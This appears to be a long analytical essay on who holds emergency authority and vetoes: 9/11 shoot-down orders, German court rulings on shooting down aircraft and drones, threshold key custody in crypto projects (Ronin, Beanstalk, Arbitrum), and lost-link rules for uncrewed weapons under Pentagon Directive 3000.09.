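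Even the 10:31 order did not reach the pilots. According to RFE/RL, Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, said the commander for the north-east did not pass it on because he did not know what it would entail. Leaders in Washington believed the pilots had permission to fire. At one point Cheney wrongly thought the pilots had already shot down a couple of aircraft, according to Fox News' *Cheney thought jets were downed*.

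The commander who held the order back was the last person able to stop it, although he seems to have acted out of confusion and not because he objected. If United 93 had still been flying, many people might have died because of his decision. But all four hijacked aircraft had already crashed, so the pilots could only have shot down an airliner that had not been hijacked. The order treated an airliner as hijacked if its pilot ignored military instructions to land, so one with a broken radio might have counted.

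### Authority for two generals

Within about two weeks, Bush had authorized two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down without consulting him first. One was Arnold, who covered the 48 contiguous states, and the other was Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz in Alaska. General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD, disclosed the authorization to the New York Times. The paper's report, *Generals Given Power to Order Downing of Jets* (Schmitt, 2001), described Arnold and Schwartz as midlevel generals.

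"If there's time, we'd go all the way to the President," Eberhart said in The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'*. Otherwise, the standing orders had been "pushed down to the regional level". He and the Pentagon described the power as a last resort. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told travellers that there were "a lot of safeguards in place", according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Generals now able to down airplanes* (2001). Rumsfeld and General Henry Shelton, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had also written new rules of engagement for pilots.

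The Bush administration's arrangement is predelegation with conventional weapons, and it resembles the air-defence authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders in 1956. The general judges whether there is time to call. The main difference is that the Bush administration announced the arrangement at once, so Congress and the public could object. It is unclear how much of the arrangement still applies.

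Delegation fixed only part of what went wrong on 11 September. It removed the minutes it took to get the order from the White House to NORAD. But the sector also did not pass the order to the pilots, and only better instructions for both could fix that. The new rules of engagement may therefore have mattered more than who gave the order.

### The German Act and the people on board

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. A police helicopter and two fighters followed him while the police evacuated high-rise buildings. About half an hour after the hijacking began, it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He landed after getting the telephone call he had demanded.

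This incident and the American attacks led to the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) sets out the steps the Act required. The armed forces first had to observe the aircraft and try to warn and redirect it. If that failed, they could force it off course, force it to land, threaten to fire or fire warning shots. They could shoot it down only if the circumstances showed that somebody meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop it. Only the defence minister, or the cabinet member deputizing for him, could give that order, whereas in the United States generals received the authority to give it.

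Six frequent flyers complained that the Act let the state kill them for being victims of a hijacking. The court agreed and struck down the power to shoot. It argued mainly that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane cannot escape or influence what happens. By killing them to save others, the state would use them as a means of rescue and so treat them as objects, which violates the guarantee of human dignity in Germany's constitution.

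The court went through the usual replies and rejected each one:

- Passengers do not accept this risk when they board. The court called that idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It does not matter that they may be about to die anyway, because a life has the same protection however short it will be.
- They do not become part of the weapon because a hijacker has seized the aircraft.
- They have no duty to sacrifice themselves for the community, at least when the attack does not aim to destroy the state.
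- The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

A second argument was that the minister might have to decide on poor evidence. The pilots' association, Vereinigung Cockpit, told the court that fighters can get only so close to a suspicious aircraft, and that even in ideal weather their pilots learn only vague information at best. It said the hijackers' aims would usually remain guesswork until the end. The cabin crew's union added that messages from the cabin reach the minister through the cockpit and the ground, picking up errors on the way, while the situation on board may change within seconds. The court also noted that people on board might make the shot unnecessary. In its account of 11 September, it mentioned that passengers had possibly forced United 93 off its course.

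The argument from evidence weakens as the evidence of an attack improves, but the argument from dignity applies even if the minister is certain. Suppose an aircraft carries 100 people and would kill 500 more on the ground in an attack. Shooting it down would kill 100 people, ignoring falling debris, while waiting would lead to 600 deaths if it is an attack and none if it is not. Shooting therefore leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance of an attack is above one in six. The chance is probably far below that for an airliner that has merely stopped answering, but it may be far above it for one that turns towards a capital an hour after others have hit buildings.

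Critics can fairly answer that when the outcome is certain, the rule saves nobody on the aircraft and leaves the people below to die. The court accepted this result because it held that the state may not weigh the two groups against each other at all.

It saw no such problem if an aircraft carried only attackers, who could save themselves by turning away, or carried nobody. The 2026 drone legislation depends on the second exception.

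### A cabinet that must decide as a body

The Act also set out who decided whether to use the armed forces at all, with an exception for emergencies. The defence minister decided if a threat was confined to one federal state. If it affected more than one, the whole cabinet had to decide, because the constitution gives that power to "the Federal Government". If the cabinet could not decide in time, the defence minister could decide in consultation with the interior minister and seek the cabinet's decision afterwards.

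Parliament expected that the exception would normally apply. The minister who wanted to act could also decide that there was no time to ask the others. Break-glass access in a hospital has the same weakness.

In 2006 the court held that urgency could not justify this. The Federal Constitutional Court (2012), sitting with all its judges, confirmed that ruling and gave fuller reasons. Other parts of the constitution expressly let another authority act when time is short, for example to search a home. The article on disasters affecting several states contains no such exception, and its drafters had debated the domestic use of soldiers at length. The court concluded that the cabinet may not delegate the decision, Parliament may not reassign it, and nobody may use unwritten emergency powers in its place. On 20 March 2013 it declared the minister's power to decide in urgent cases void. The other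 provisions under review survived, according to the court's press release, *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2013).

The obvious objection is that a cabinet decision takes too long. At 800 km/h an airliner covers 400 km in half an hour, enough to pass over several of Germany's 16 states before ministers can confer. Because such a threat crosses state borders, it requires a cabinet decision, the slowest procedure. The cabinet must also approve milder measures, including warning shots. Fighters may check on an aircraft and guide it as technical assistance, but once it is clear that somebody intends to use it as a weapon, they need the cabinet's decision before going further.

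In 2006 the judges acknowledged that there would generally be too little time to take such measures in the way the constitution requires. In 2012 they held that a gap in protection did not justify departing from the constitution's wording. Closing the gap would take a constitutional amendment, and an attempt after the 2006 judgment to extend the military's powers had failed for lack of the necessary majority. Even Justice Reinhard Gaier, who dissented because he thought the constitution barred the use of military weapons in disaster relief altogether, agreed with his colleagues about the cabinet.

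An American general who could not reach the President in time could fire, whereas the German armed forces may not act if ministers cannot meet in time. The German rule fully preserves the cabinet's power to refuse, but it lets some attacks succeed that the armed forces could have stopped.

### Firing without a law

The 2006 judgment held only that the German Parliament could not make a shoot-down lawful in advance. A minister might still order one and answer for it afterwards, and the judgment left open how criminal law would treat him.

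This possibility is an emergency path of the unwritten kind that Feaver described to the senators. It has no stated trigger, and anyone a pilot will obey can use it. Its defenders could say that personal risk is a good safeguard, because a minister who may go to prison will fire only if he is almost certain, whereas a statute would make the decision easier and more routine. But the controllers and pilots he needs face the same risk, and it is more likely to deter an honest minister than a reckless one. A minister who announced beforehand that he would ignore the ruling would in effect be giving himself predelegated authority without the written limits.

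The pilot would then hold the last effective veto. Jack Fenimore, a retired general who had commanded New York's National Guard, told The Christian Science Monitor (*Shooting airliners*) that a pilot must decide for himself whether "this is an order you can carry out". One of the two pilots who flew towards New York on 11 September was also a full-time airline pilot. An American pilot would at least have had a lawful order, whereas a German pilot could not know in advance whether a court would treat firing as a crime.

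### Drones and the defence ministry

Drones raised the question again, but the 2006 judgment had left it easier to answer for them because nobody is on board. Sightings over German infrastructure and military sites rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and federal police recorded more than 1,000 suspicious flights in 2025. The armed forces could lend detection equipment and force a drone away, but the Act did not let them fire on it.

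In December 2025 the government proposed to change this. Its bill to amend the Act, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2025), would allow the armed forces to use weapons or jammers against a drone to prevent a catastrophe. The explanatory notes limit this to drones that seem intended for use against people's lives or critical facilities and can't be stopped any other way.

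The bill also moves the decision from the defence minister to the Ministry of Defence. Previously the minister, or his deputy in the cabinet, had to decide in person and consult the interior minister. Under the bill the ministry only has to inform the Interior Ministry promptly. According to the government's notes, the ministry can delegate the decision down the military chain of command, and could pass certain powers to the head of the Air Force. The interior minister loses a chance to argue, but he had no veto, because the law only required that he be consulted.

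The lower house, the Bundestag, passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026 with the votes of the governing parties and the far-right AfD, according to Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026). The upper house then backed it, according to Particle's *Bundesrat Backs Law Authorizing Bundeswehr to Shoot Down Threat Drones*. The law takes effect the day after publication. The table shows who decides under the amended Act and the court's rulings.

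| Situation | Who decides | What the armed forces may do |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in difficulty, with no sign of an attack | Air traffic control asks, the armed forces help | Check, guide or warn it |
| Manned aircraft threatening a catastrophe in one state | The state asks, the Ministry of Defence decides | Force it off course or to land, threaten to fire, fire warning shots |
| Manned aircraft threatening a catastrophe in several states | The whole cabinet | The same |
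| Drone threatening a catastrophe in one state | The state asks, the Ministry of Defence decides | Jam it or shoot it down |
| Drones threatening a catastrophe in several states | The whole cabinet | Jam them or shoot them down |
| Foreign military drone | The armed forces, as national defence | Shoot it down |

The law sets no time limit for any of these decisions. For a drone in one state, the speed of the decision will depend on how quickly the state asks and how far down the ministry has delegated. The state can prevent a deployment by not requesting one, so both the state and the ministry keep a veto. A coordinated attack on several states would still need a cabinet decision, although the government's notes list simultaneous attacks in different places among the dangers.

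The last row may matter most. If a drone belongs to a foreign military, shooting it down counts as defence, and neither the state nor the cabinet has to approve. Federal police must pass any evidence of this to the armed forces, who then judge for themselves whether they may act. That evidence is often thin, because the pilots are frequently untraceable, according to Reuters. The parliamentary research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), treats the question of who sent a drone as a separate legal problem.

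The opposition parties disagreed about whether the law went too far. According to the Bundestag interior committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Left party thought the law broke the constitutional limits on using soldiers at home, and that shooting down a drone carrying chemical or radioactive material would not remove the danger. The Greens complained that the law changed almost nothing and left federal and state authorities free to blame one another. In August 2026, after another drone attack, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen (2026) called on the government to treat drones as a threat to internal security as well as a military one.

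The committee also asked the government to consider letting the operators of power stations, waterworks and similar sites detect and repel drones themselves, because the authorities cannot always arrive in time. The AfD voted for the request but warned that operators might make mistakes and apply inconsistent standards. An operator with that authority could decide in seconds, and no ministry or state government would be able to refuse.

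## Lost keys and emergency powers in shared cryptographic custody

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder read encrypted data or sign instructions that a computer will carry out, such as an order to move money. If only one person holds the key, the owners can lose whatever it protects when that person dies or steals it, so organizations divide control among several people. Software can enforce the requirement that several of them agree. They usually have hours or days to decide, whereas a power station operator who can shoot down drones may have only seconds.

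Many of these organizations hold cryptocurrency. The public can see their transactions, and the organizations often explain in detail what went wrong after a theft, so there is more evidence about how their emergency paths fail than about how those for nuclear weapons do. The stakes are much lower, but the rules have the same structure.

### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) introduces its main idea with a puzzle. Eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 possible groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks. Each scientist must carry a key for every group of five among the other ten, or 252 keys.

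Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised a way to share a secret using arithmetic instead of padlocks. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Each holder gets one point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x. The first gets 11 (at x = 1), the second 15 (at x = 2) and the third 19 (at x = 3). Any two holders can work out the line and see where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

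If recovering the secret should require three holders, a parabola replaces the line, because three points determine a parabola. Higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Practical versions use a finite set of numbers, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to someone with too few points.

Shamir suggested splitting a key into 2m − 1 pieces, any m of which can recover it. Chidera (2022) explains in notes on the paper that this balances protection against loss with protection against theft. With five pieces and a threshold of three, the owners can lose two pieces and still recover the key, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three learns nothing about it.

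The holders have to put the key together to use it, and whoever does this could keep a copy and act alone next time, much as a nuclear custodian can once headquarters has released the code. A threshold signature avoids this problem because each holder uses his piece to make part of a signature, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. A simpler method gives each holder a separate key, and the software acts only when m of the n holders have signed.

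All these methods count keys but cannot verify who is using them. If one person controls three of five keys, or a thief has stolen three, the software accepts them as if three people had agreed.

### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional society for cryptographers, could not count the votes in its 2025 election. Members voted online from 13 October to 14 November to fill seven posts, including the presidency (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three had to take part so that no two could collude to fix the outcome or read individual votes, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*.

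One trustee then permanently lost his part of the key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in its full announcement, which the mailing-list post *When your security is too secure* reproduces. Because the rule was 3-of-3, each trustee had a veto, and this one used his by accident. A trustee who disliked the likely result could have done the same on purpose by claiming to have lost his part. Nobody has suggested that this happened, but if it had, the other trustees could not have proved it.

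The association decided to vote again, with voting open until 20 December. According to CyberMaterial, the trustee resigned, and any two of the three trustees will be able to decrypt future results. Suppose, for illustration, that each trustee has a 10 percent chance of being unable to take part and a 5 percent chance of being dishonest or having his key stolen. The count would fail 27 percent of the time under the old rule and 2.8 percent under the new one. But two colluding trustees could now read the ballots, and the chance that trustees could misuse their keys would rise from about 0.01 percent to 0.7 percent.

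The association could have kept the stricter rule, because losing a key delayed it by only about five weeks. It presumably judged that volunteers are more likely to lose keys than to conspire. A government that must respond to an attack has a stronger reason to want a fallback, because it cannot try again a month later.

### What a fallback costs the holders

Organizations that share keys usually rely on one or more of three fallbacks: a recovery quorum, a time-lock or an emergency council.

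A recovery quorum is a group that can rebuild or replace a key if its usual holders cannot use it. The best-known example protects the root key of the internet's naming system, which lets computers check that an address is genuine. In the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, Richard Lamb of ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet names, says that five of seven key-holders could decrypt the key if disasters struck both American coasts. Any four of their pieces reveal nothing about the key, according to *The Joy of Cryptography*. However, five holders could also combine their pieces when there has been no disaster. Lamb's reference to decrypting the key suggests that they would also need an encrypted copy of it, which whoever guards the copy could refuse to hand over.

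A time-lock gives the other holders time to notice a request and cancel it. But a thief who has stolen one holder's key can cancel legitimate requests too.

An emergency council is a small group that can act immediately. It may do something the wider membership would have refused, and anyone who controls enough of its members gains all its powers.

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose five people share control. Each has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable when needed and a 5 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that he is dishonest or someone else has his key. All these events are independent. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the holders cannot act if at least three are unreachable. The probability of this is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86 percent. The rule is open to abuse if at least three are compromised.

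| Rule | Chance that the holders are blocked | Chance that the rule is open to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.86 percent | 0.12 percent |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8.1 percent | 0.003 percent |
| Any 4 of 5, or any 2 in an emergency | 0.05 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Any 4 of 5, or any 2 in an emergency after a delay in which any holder can cancel | 0.05 percent, if nobody cancels and the emergency can wait | 0.006 percent |

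Requiring four of the five holders instead of three makes abuse much less likely, but the holders then cannot act about one time in twelve. Adding an emergency path for any two of them almost eliminates this problem but makes abuse about 750 times more likely. If the two can declare the emergency themselves, they can always act together, so the organization has in effect adopted a 2-of-5 rule. Lowering the ordinary threshold to three would be better. The holders would be unable to act less than 1 percent of the time, and the risk of abuse would be about a twentieth of that under the 2-of-5 rule.

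The organization could instead ask a sixth person to certify the emergency. If he is exactly as reliable as the five holders, the chances of blocking and abuse are the same as under the plain 3-of-5 rule. The extra person therefore helps only if he is easier to reach or harder to corrupt than the holders.

A delay is much more effective against abuse. Thieves with two or three keys succeed only if every honest holder is out of reach until the delay ends. Almost half of the remaining 0.006 percent risk comes from the ordinary route, which four thieves can use without waiting.

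The delay also has drawbacks. Any holder, including a compromised one, can now block the emergency path, and there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of the five is compromised (1 − 0.95⁵). A delay long enough for people to respond also makes the path useless when action is needed within minutes, as with a hijacked airliner. The figure of 0.006 percent assumes that everyone within reach notices a request. If they notice only half the time, the chance of abuse rises to about 0.4 percent, more than sixty times as high.

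### Ronin and the permission nobody revoked

Ronin is a network built for the online game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held players' deposits of cryptocurrency while they used equivalent tokens in the game. Nine validators controlled the bridge. These are computers that check and sign transactions, and any five could approve a withdrawal. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, so it needed at least one outside signature to approve one.

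Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), the company's account of the theft, explains how it lost this safeguard. In November 2021 the network had an "immense user load", and Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a community organization that ran one of the other validators, to help distribute free transactions to players. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group whose members usually govern it by voting with digital tokens.) The Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

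On 23 March 2022, hackers who had gained access through a Sky Mavis employee took control of the company's four validators and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. They stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC (a token worth one dollar), roughly $600 million in all. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers.

Before November 2021, Sky Mavis could not approve a withdrawal alone. It had no veto either, since the other five validators could have approved one without it. The permission to sign for the Axie DAO gave its systems five signatures, enough to approve or block any withdrawal regardless of the other four validators. When the arrangement ended, Sky Mavis lost the authority to sign for the Axie DAO but kept the ability, much as American commanders reportedly kept their codes after the rollback of about 1993.

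Counting only keys makes it easy to underestimate the effect. Suppose the bridge keeps its 5-of-9 rule and each validator has a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If all nine are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least five is about 1 in 30,000. If four are on the same company's systems and would be compromised together, the chance rises to about 1.1 percent, because the thief needs to compromise only that company and one more validator. With the leftover permission, the thief needs to compromise only the company, so the chance is 5 percent.

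Even without the permission, the Axie DAO's independence was doubtful, since it existed to support the same game. White, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, also pointed out that there were few validators compared with the thousands of miners then processing transactions on Ethereum, the much larger network where the bridge held its deposits.

Sky Mavis took six days to discover the theft because it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed until a user was unable to withdraw money. A time-lock would probably have helped little, because a delay of one or two days would have passed before anyone looked.

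Sky Mavis first planned to require eight of the nine signatures, according to Fortune. This would have made theft harder, but any two unavailable validators could have stopped every withdrawal, and the company, which ran four validators, would have had a veto. It later added more validators and set a target of 21, with over 100 as a long-term goal. More validators make the bridge safer only if different people run them on separate systems.

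The redesigned bridge also required more signatures for larger withdrawals. FXStreet (2022) reported that withdrawals below $1 million would need approval from 70 percent of the validators and larger ones 90 percent, and that total withdrawals would initially be limited to $50 million a day. The daily limit is probably the most useful change, because it reduces the damage even if a thief holds enough keys. But if a theft again went unnoticed for six days, the thief could still take $300 million, about half of what the hackers took in 2022.

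Sky Mavis said it had "made some trade-offs" while racing for mainstream adoption, according to Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*. Its list of security improvements included audits, staff training and rewards of up to $1 million for reporting flaws. The list did not include expiry dates for temporary permissions, though the company's promise to verify every connection may cover them. An expiry date at the end of December 2021 would have closed the route that the hackers used three months later.

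### Beanstalk and the emergency vote

The Ronin hackers used an old exception that everybody had forgotten, whereas Beanstalk's exception was part of its published rules. Beanstalk issued a digital coin meant to stay at one dollar, and its depositors could vote on changes. According to Halborn, a security company, a proposal could skip the standard process if two-thirds of the votes supported it, and could then take effect 24 hours after it was proposed.

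On 17 April 2022 an attacker used this rule to pass two proposals that transferred the project's assets, mostly to the attacker and partly to a donation address for Ukraine. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), by the development team Beanstalk Farms, puts the loss at about $77 million in users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. Halborn gives a total of $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

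The attacker got the votes with a flash loan, which the borrower must take out and repay in a single transaction. Beanstalk allotted votes by money rather than by person, so one person with enough money could be the whole majority, even if he had borrowed it for a moment. Requiring two-thirds instead of a simple majority therefore only increased the amount he had to borrow, without ensuring that many people agreed.

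The delay also came at the wrong time. Since the attacker had the votes only during the loan, the 24 hours must have passed before the decisive vote. Depositors could have read the proposals during that day, but they had little reason to expect that proposals without much support would pass. The proposals took effect as soon as they had enough votes. If the delay had come after the vote, depositors would have known that the proposals had passed and would have had a day to withdraw their money or ask the developers to intervene.

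As with break-glass access in hospitals, the people who wanted to use the exception also decided when it applied. This might be acceptable if there were many voters with different interests, but in this case one attacker held most of the votes.

After the theft, Beanstalk's developers used an emergency power of their own to shut off voting and pause the whole project. They might have prevented the theft the same way if they had recognized the danger during the 24 hours. But if a few developers could suspend everyone else's votes, the depositors had less control than the voting rules suggested, even before the attack.

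It is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the emergency rule. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Omniscia, which audited Beanstalk, said the code in use differed from the code it had reviewed. The developers disputed Omniscia's account.

### Freezing a thief's money

An emergency council can also work as intended and still worry the people it protects. Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, and holders of its ARB token govern it through the Arbitrum DAO. They also hold elections twice a year for a 12-person Security Council, according to Parameter. Any nine members can change the network's core software immediately, without a token-holder vote.

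The council has often used this power for repairs. On 13 October 2025 the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, told the council about a software flaw at 12:23 p.m. New York time, and the council had installed a fix by 2:30 p.m. (Arbitrum Foundation, *Security Council Emergency Action*, 2025).

In April 2026 the council used its emergency power to take control of somebody's money, the first such case described here. Thieves had stolen about $292 million from Kelp DAO, another cryptocurrency project, and part of the money was in an account on Arbitrum. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council changed the software so that it could move the funds as if the account's owner had ordered the transfer. It moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to an address from which only the Arbitrum DAO can release it, and then restored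 the original software. The notice gives the time as 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day, so the freeze must have happened on the evening of the 20th.

The council's default was to "do nothing" about the stolen money, Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, told Parameter. Members then thought of a way to isolate the funds without affecting other users. Within hours the thief began trying to move the rest of the stolen money, so waiting for a vote would probably have meant losing it.

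Almost everyone who replied on the Foundation's forum supported the freeze, but several were troubled by the power behind it. Their main objections were:

- The council had moved money without the account owner's consent, and it could do the same to any other account.
- It had published no criteria for using the power. One commenter said the network had been lucky that the members' intentions were honest, and that "Governance shouldn't rely on luck."
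- Nobody knew whether outside authorities had asked for the freeze, or whether they needed to.
- The power had no end date. Robby Greenfield, another commenter, wanted to know what would have to happen before Arbitrum could give it up.

Greenfield compared Arbitrum with Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service affected by the same theft. Aave's voters could not change its risk settings quickly enough in the emergency, when about $8 billion was exposed, but no small group could act against its users. Greenfield thought that neither model was wrong and that the freeze was the right decision.

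Another commenter defended the council by saying it had authority to act only within a narrow scope, but Greenfield seems right that its authority was broader. The council chose to freeze one account and leave the release of the money to the DAO, but any nine members could have changed the software in other ways. A narrower power would let them only freeze funds, and a freeze could lapse after a fixed time unless the token holders confirmed it.

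The 9-of-12 rule protects users against stolen keys. If each member had a 5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance of nine being compromised would be less than one in two billion. But the rule gives much less protection against honest members who agree on something users would have refused, or who all face the same pressure from a government. Nine members had been able to move users' money without the users' keys for as long as they had held the power to change the software, though before the freeze users could reasonably believe that nobody could.

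### Who protects the voters' own route

The council is an exception to the token holders' authority, but they sometimes depend on it to keep that authority. The token holders' most important decisions pass through a time-lock on Ethereum before taking effect. On 22 May 2026 the Arbitrum Foundation told the council about a flaw that would have let anyone cut off the connection that delivers those decisions to the time-lock. The token holders could still have voted, but their decisions about the network's core rules would not have taken effect.

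According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) for 24 May, no funds were at risk. An attacker exploiting the flaw would have had to wait seven days, during which the council could have stopped the attempt. The council could also have restored the connection afterwards. It blocked the attack about 66 hours after learning of the flaw.

The seven-day delay worked here because somebody was watching and could act within it. The token holders could not have stopped an attacker from disabling their votes, because their own decisions on core rules take at least 18 days after the vote to come into force. The council could therefore have escaped their supervision by doing nothing. There is no sign that it wanted to, but a delay that only the council can act within is a weak check on the council.

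### Quick to freeze, slow to release

The council froze funds again at 00:08 UTC on 30 October 2026, seizing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after thieves stole money from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. On 5 November Binance asked the Arbitrum DAO to return the funds.

CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reported that the vote reached quorum on 2 December, with 160.6 million ARB in favor against a required 150 million. Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a wait of at least 18 more days. Even without delays, the owner would wait almost eight weeks to recover money that the council had frozen in one transaction.

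This division of powers is sensible for stolen money, because a freeze stops the thief from spending it and can be undone, while paying it to the wrong person may be irreversible. It is harder on an innocent owner whose account is frozen by mistake, since the council can freeze it immediately but he must then persuade thousands of strangers to vote in his favor.

According to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*, an injunction issued by an Abu Dhabi court on 18 November names the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding the assets. The proposal forbids any transfer while a court order prevents it. The thief had been able to move the money without anyone's permission, but once the council froze it, the voters and the court could each prevent its release.

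Binance has also offered to pay council members' legal costs and liabilities arising from both the freeze and the release, with no financial limit or end date. Without such protection, members might refuse to act in an emergency for fear of being sued. But the offer comes from the party that stands to get the money back. If such offers became normal, members would face less personal risk when they froze funds for a rich company than for a victim who could not cover the members' legal costs.

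## Uncrewed weapons that lose their link

An uncrewed vehicle loses its link when it can no longer communicate with its operator. Jamming, hills, distance and broken equipment can all cause this. Somebody has to decide beforehand what the vehicle will do if this happens. If the vehicle is armed, that decision creates an emergency path and determines whether losing contact stops an attack or lets it go ahead.

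### What a weapon can do when contact fails

Designers and crews can choose among six main behaviours for a weapon that loses its link, and they sometimes combine several in sequence. For example, a drone might circle for ten minutes in case contact returns and then fly home.

| Programmed behaviour | Who chose the target | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | There is no attack | The enemy may follow it to its operator |
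| Loiter until contact returns | There is no attack | It may run out of fuel or be an easy target |
| Land | There is no attack | The enemy may capture it |
| Destroy itself | There is no attack | Debris may hurt people below |
| Continue to a target already chosen | The operator, before the link failed | Nobody can call off the attack if the situation changes |
| Choose a new target | Software, within limits that people set beforehand | It may attack something that no person would have chosen |

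The first four can cause accidents, but they give the vehicle no authority to kill. The operator can still prevent an attack by withholding his approval. If the vehicle continues to a target he has already chosen, he has agreed to the attack but can no longer cancel it.

Letting a weapon choose a new target after it loses its link predelegates authority to a machine, as Eisenhower predelegated it to his commanders. A program usually cannot recognize, as a commander can, when a situation fits the wording of its instructions but not their purpose. However, it will not exceed those instructions out of ambition or panic.

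Even harmless lost-link behaviours can fail. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own MQ-9 Reaper drones over northern Afghanistan after the operators lost control of it and it flew on towards the border.

### The American rule on lost communications

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which rewrote the original 2012 version. The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

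The 2012 edition of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack new targets on their own. They could still attack targets that an operator had already selected.

The 2023 edition no longer contains this rule. Its nearest equivalent requires all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A weapon without a link cannot obtain input, so it must stop once it can no longer keep within its limits. Until then, an autonomous weapon may go on attacking without a link.

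Dropping the 2012 rule changed less than it seems to, because the rule was a condition that semi-autonomous weapons had to meet to avoid a review by senior officials. The Department could still approve a weapon that chose new targets after losing its link if it passed the review. Under the 2023 edition, a drone that attacks its operator's targets while connected and picks its own when cut off has an autonomous mode, so it normally needs the review as well. The main loss is a plain design instruction that an engineer could test by switching off the radio. The review now depends on someone recognizing that a drone's behavior after losing its link makes it an autonomous weapon.

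The boundary between an old target and a new one is also less sharp than the table above suggests. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. If the link then fails, the drone can pick any tank in that formation and still count as semi-autonomous. A drone sent to find any tank of a certain model counts as autonomous, because a model is too general to be a specific group.

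Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a chosen tank has driven off by then and a lorry has taken its place, the missile may hit the lorry, although nobody delegated that choice to it.

Under the directive, an autonomous gun that protects a deployed uncrewed vessel against other equipment, such as incoming drones, needs no senior review if an operator supervises it and can stop it. If an enemy jams the vessel's link, the gun still works but nobody is supervising it, so the reason for the exemption is gone. The directive also has no explicit instruction on whether the gun must then stop firing.

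### Three approvals and a waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. Any one of the three can stop the weapon at either stage. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. But these officials approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it, and have no say in a particular attack.

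In "cases of urgent military need", any one of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review requirements. If the Deputy Secretary agrees, the other officials lose their vetoes. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision in a collection of AI laws and proposals, would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers. This would help Congress object, but it would not restore the officials' vetoes.

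When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the review, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss it "with regard to any particular weapon system". The public therefore cannot tell how the review works in practice or whether the Department has approved a weapon that chooses new targets after losing its link.

People often think the directive is stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Breaking Defense found that the revision added clarifications but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

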